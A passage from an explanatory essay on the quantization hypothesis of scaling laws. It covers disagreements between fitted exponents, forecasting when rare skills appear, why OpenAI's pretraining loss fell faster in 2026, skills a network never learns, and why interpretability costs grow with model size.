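For the same Farseer runs, which exponent is larger depends on the formula fitted. Loss falls more steeply with parameters under Chinchilla's sum, as the quantization model predicts, but more steeply with data under the more accurate formula. The exponents are also much smaller under the more accurate formula, because the irreducible loss is estimated at 0.03 instead of 0.45. Videau and colleagues warn against concluding that the true irreducible loss is near zero. The data cannot determine it, because none of their runs were large enough for the loss to level off.

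This makes every comparison in this section less certain, including those that count against the quantization model. A pair of exponents taken from Chinchilla's additive formula may depend as much on the formula as on the networks.

The more accurate formula supports the predicted relation on SK-Grid, where the fitted data exponent is 0.20 and the predicted one is 0.18, but not on Farseer. A separate check on Farseer also disagrees with the quantization model, under which the best number of tokens per parameter should rise with computation. Videau and colleagues estimated this ratio from the measured slopes of the loss and found that it fell by roughly 28% for every tenfold increase in computation. They attribute the different trends in the two sets to differences in data and architecture.

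In these fits, the exponent a corresponds to ρ. It is 0.73 on SK-Grid, close to the 0.80 from the smaller experiment, but only 0.32 on Farseer. At 0.32, a network with room for a million quanta and enough data for a million would learn only about 115,000 of them. That is hard to reconcile with the original model, in which network size and data each set a separate limit and the lower limit determines how many quanta the network learns.

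Nor does an interaction between parameters and data show that skills are discrete. It will appear in many theories where both resources limit the same quantity, whether that quantity is a number of skills or the fineness with which a network approximates a smooth function. Kaplan and colleagues already used such a formula in 2020, three years before the quantization model:

L = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^(α_D)

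where N_c and D_c are constants. If its two exponents obey the quantization model's relation, this is exactly SoftQ with ρ = 1 + α and no irreducible loss, yet Kaplan and colleagues had not assumed that networks learn separate skills.

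## What the hypothesis implies for forecasting abilities and interpreting models

If networks learn skills in order of how often they are used, anyone who could estimate the frequency of a skill that no network has yet could also estimate the scale at which networks will learn it. Each new skill would also be rarer than the last, which would affect what users notice and how hard larger models are to interpret.

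### Forecasting the scale at which a skill appears

Michaud and colleagues assumed that a network learns a quantum once its training data contain τ examples of it. A skill with use frequency p therefore needs

D = τ/p

samples, and a skill ten times rarer needs ten times as much data.

The number of parameters depends on the skill's rank. Use frequencies fall as k^(−(α+1)), so a skill with frequency p has a rank proportional to p^(−1/(α+1)). The network needs room for every quantum down to that rank, and each takes up the same number of parameters, so

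N ∝ p^(−1/(α+1))

With Pythia's α of 0.083, learning a skill that is ten times rarer takes about 8.4 times as many parameters (10^(1/1.083)). With Chinchilla's α of 0.35, it takes 5.5 times as many.

Nobody knows τ or the number of parameters per quantum, but one skill with a known threshold would be enough to calibrate the forecast. Suppose a skill that helps on one token in a million first appears in a network with 1 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens. A skill that helps on one token in 10 million should then appear at 8.4 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the larger network would need about 84 times as much.

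Gu and colleagues came closest to a test in language models, using invented biographies. A fact ten times rarer needed about 7.4 times as many parameters, while the loss on web text implied a factor of 6.0. Nam and colleagues also forecast when small networks would learn each of five parities. Both groups set the frequencies themselves and made the items about equally difficult.

Natural skills have neither advantage. Researchers can't look for a missing skill inside existing models, so they would have to estimate its frequency from text by deciding which tokens it would help predict. For addition they could search for written sums, but addition also helps predict text in invoices, ages and football scores. It is hard to imagine a search that would find the tokens that depend on being able to invent a proof. If the frequency estimate is off by a factor of ten, the forecast parameter count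 is off by a factor of 8.4.

Misjudging a skill's difficulty tenfold throws off a forecast as much as misjudging its frequency tenfold, because the formula for learning time is κ/p, where κ is difficulty and p is frequency. Copies of the same network can also differ by chance in what they learn. Many tests require several skills, so a forecast for a test needs the frequency of each.

Developers can predict a model's loss much better than its abilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said of OpenAI's chart of its models' losses that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

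### Each new skill affects less text

At α = 0.083, a network that grows from 1,000 quanta to 2,000 gets better at predicting about 3.0% of tokens, and the average new quantum helps on one token in 33,000. A network that grows from 1 million quanta to 2 million gets better at predicting 1.7% of tokens, but the average new quantum helps on one token in 59 million. Someone who reads 100,000 tokens of ordinary text a week would have a use for a typical one of these skills about once every 11 years.

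Most users should therefore notice improvements in pretraining less and less. But the combined effect of the skills shrinks much more slowly than the effect of each one, and a skill that is rare in text can be valuable to the people who need it. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's figures for log-perplexity, another name for average loss. They fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. Mathematicians will have noticed the later fall to 0.76 more than most people did, because the model that reached it began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

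Users' impressions are a poor test of this prediction, because users see models only after further training. As Kaplan points out, pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). Mowshowitz observes that pretraining loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Users saw large improvements in those years, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability metrics, driven by reasoning models.

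The opposite happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster but two broad indexes of capability stayed on trend, as Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports. One would expect this if the new skills were too rare to matter much on general tests. The evaluation organisation METR has offered another hypothesis, that models may differ in how well they use a large number of output tokens. The indexes cannot distinguish between these explanations because they measure models after all stages of training.

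Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much of the progress in open models loss doesn't capture. It compares reasoning models whose base models had the same loss. Their capability scores rose about half as fast over time as those of the best open models (95% interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether he measured loss on code, web text or other pretraining data. So if closed models behave the same way, even a perfect forecast of pretraining loss would miss much of what models can do.

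### Why loss can fall faster than the scaling law suggests

The accelerating decline in OpenAI's loss seems to conflict with a theory of diminishing returns. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated the acceleration from the losses of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on code that the company had kept out of training. They fitted two straight segments to log-perplexity against release date. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

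In the quantization model, a tenfold increase in parameters always cuts the reducible loss by the same fraction, about 17% at α = 0.083, so the absolute drop gets smaller each time. If developers kept the same method and scaled it up at a steady rate, loss would fall by less each year. An acceleration means that scale grew faster than before, that methods improved, or that the measurement is misleading.

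The model predicts loss for a fixed training method, but it does not predict how quickly methods improve. A better architecture might fit each quantum into fewer parameters, a better training algorithm might learn it in fewer steps, and better data might contain more examples of useful skills. Each of these could lower the whole loss curve without changing its exponent. If a developer made such improvements every few months, loss could fall at almost any speed.

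Improvements of this kind have been large. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of the public training recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At their largest training budget, better data reduced the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. They measured performance on ten fairly easy benchmarks because losses are hard to compare between models trained on different data. In the quantization model, better data would change the use frequencies, which the derivation treats as fixed.

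The break in 2026 may also have a more ordinary cause. A pseudonymous forum user, gw (*gw's Shortform*, 2026), argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that once it solved the problem, two years of research and unused computing power took effect together. If so, the steep segment is partly a catch-up, and extrapolating it would be a mistake. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not insist that it is true.

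Measurement problems could exaggerate the contrast. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for GPT-4o's change to how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. If the newer tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, so an uncorrected loss would hide some of the earlier progress. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts this. OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out code set is small.

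Even with perfect measurements, the figures would not reveal how much scale the improvement was worth. Under the Pythia exponent and with no irreducible loss, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about nine times as many parameters. If the irreducible loss were 0.5, it would take about 240 times as many. (This calculation is only an illustration, since the exponent for OpenAI's code could be quite different.)

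### Skills that a network never learns

A power law in the loss might suggest that training is working through the whole list of skills. Michaud's 2026 essay shows that this does not follow. Suppose a network never learns every M-th quantum, however large it becomes, but learns all the others in the usual order. The missing quanta have ranks M, 2M, 3M and so on, and together they account for a share of samples equal to

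[M^(−(α+1)) + (2M)^(−(α+1)) + (3M)^(−(α+1)) + …] / ζ(α+1) = M^(−(α+1))

The zeta function cancels because M^(−(α+1)) is a common factor and the remaining sum is ζ(α+1). Among the quanta beyond rank n, the network will eventually learn a fraction 1 − 1/M. Its loss when it has reached rank n is therefore

L_n ≈ a + (b − a) M^(−(α+1)) + (1 − 1/M) [(b − a) / (α ζ(α+1))] n^(−α)

Only the last term changes with scale, and its exponent is the same as before. The middle term is constant, so it raises the floor.

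For M = 10 and α = 0.083, the missing quanta account for 10^(−1.083), or 8.3%, of samples. If each quantum saves 2 nats whenever it applies, the floor rises by 0.17 nats. The table compares this network with one that skips nothing:

| Quanta learned | Samples whose quantum is missing, nothing skipped | Samples whose quantum is missing, every tenth skipped |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 54% | 56% |
| 1 million | 30% | 35% |
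| 1 billion | 17% | 23% |
| No limit | 0% | 8.3% |

A researcher who fitted a power law plus a constant to the last column would recover the right exponent but mistake the raised floor for the irreducible loss. The fit would look fine, and to notice the error the researcher would need to know the true irreducible loss, which fits to real models cannot determine. Someone who fitted no floor at all would measure a shallower slope, about 0.059 between a million and a billion quanta, and might attribute it to the data.

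Networks sometimes fail to learn a skill that would help them, as the parity networks trained only on composite samples did. A language skill could be out of reach for the same reason if its parts are useless on their own. A regular gap at every tenth rank is artificial, but the result holds as long as the same fraction of skills is missing at all ranks. If rarer skills were more likely to be missing, the exponent would change.

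Two networks with the same loss can therefore have different abilities. The network in the table that has learned a million quanta and skipped every tenth has the same loss as one that has learned only about the first 160,000 and skipped none. It lacks some common skills that the smaller network has, but has hundreds of thousands of rarer ones. This matters for Pachocki's proposal that AI developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. If all networks learned the same skills in the same order, a limit on loss would also limit the skills that come from pretraining. But two developers whose methods miss different skills could reach the same limit with models that have different abilities.

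### Finding rarer mechanisms in larger models

Understanding a model requires finding its mechanisms, and the quanta hypothesis implies that this takes more compute as models grow. In a network with a million quanta and α = 0.083, the rarest quantum helps on about one token in 40 million, so a researcher would have to run the network on about 4 billion tokens of random text to see it at work 100 times. With 10 million quanta, the rarest helps on about one token in 480 million, and 100 examples require about 48 billion tokens. Each token also takes about ten times as much compute to process in the larger network, so the total compute rises about 120-fold.

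If a sparse autoencoder includes a concept only when its frequency is above roughly one divided by the number of features, the dictionary would also need about 12 times as many features to include concepts one-twelfth as frequent.

A tool's average score would barely show that it had missed most of a network's mechanisms. One that found only the million most used mechanisms in a network with 10 million would miss 90% of them, yet it would cover 93% of the tokens on which the network uses a quantum it has learned. The 9 million it missed are also the ones that distinguish this network from a smaller one, so any new and worrying behaviour would probably come from them. Researchers who already suspect a particular behaviour can avoid most of the effort by choosing text that should trigger it, but this doesn't help with behaviour nobody has thought of.

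Michaud's essay also describes a more hopeful possibility, in which scale mostly adds mechanisms that are hard to learn but often used. Under the formula κ/p, a skill that is 1,000 times as hard and 1,000 times as common as another takes just as long to learn. If the skills learned late are like this, researchers will find them active within a few thousand tokens of ordinary text and will not need enormous dictionaries to find them. The function-vector heads in Pythia are a modest example, since they help with any prompt that gives examples of a task but form much later than induction heads.

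One could test which kind dominates by finding mechanisms that a large model has and a smaller one lacks, then counting how often the large model uses them. The search would have to avoid favouring frequently used mechanisms, or it would find them even if they were not typical of what the larger model adds.

Reinforcement learning rewards success on chosen tasks, so how strongly it reinforces a mechanism depends on how often that mechanism affects the reward, which may have little to do with its frequency in web text. For example, checking intermediate results may be uncommon in written text but useful on nearly every hard mathematics problem. A model that learned to do this would use the mechanism constantly, so researchers could find it by studying the model's solutions to a modest number of problems. Training on many narrow tasks could instead add many specialised mechanisms, each as hard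 to find as the rare quanta from pretraining.
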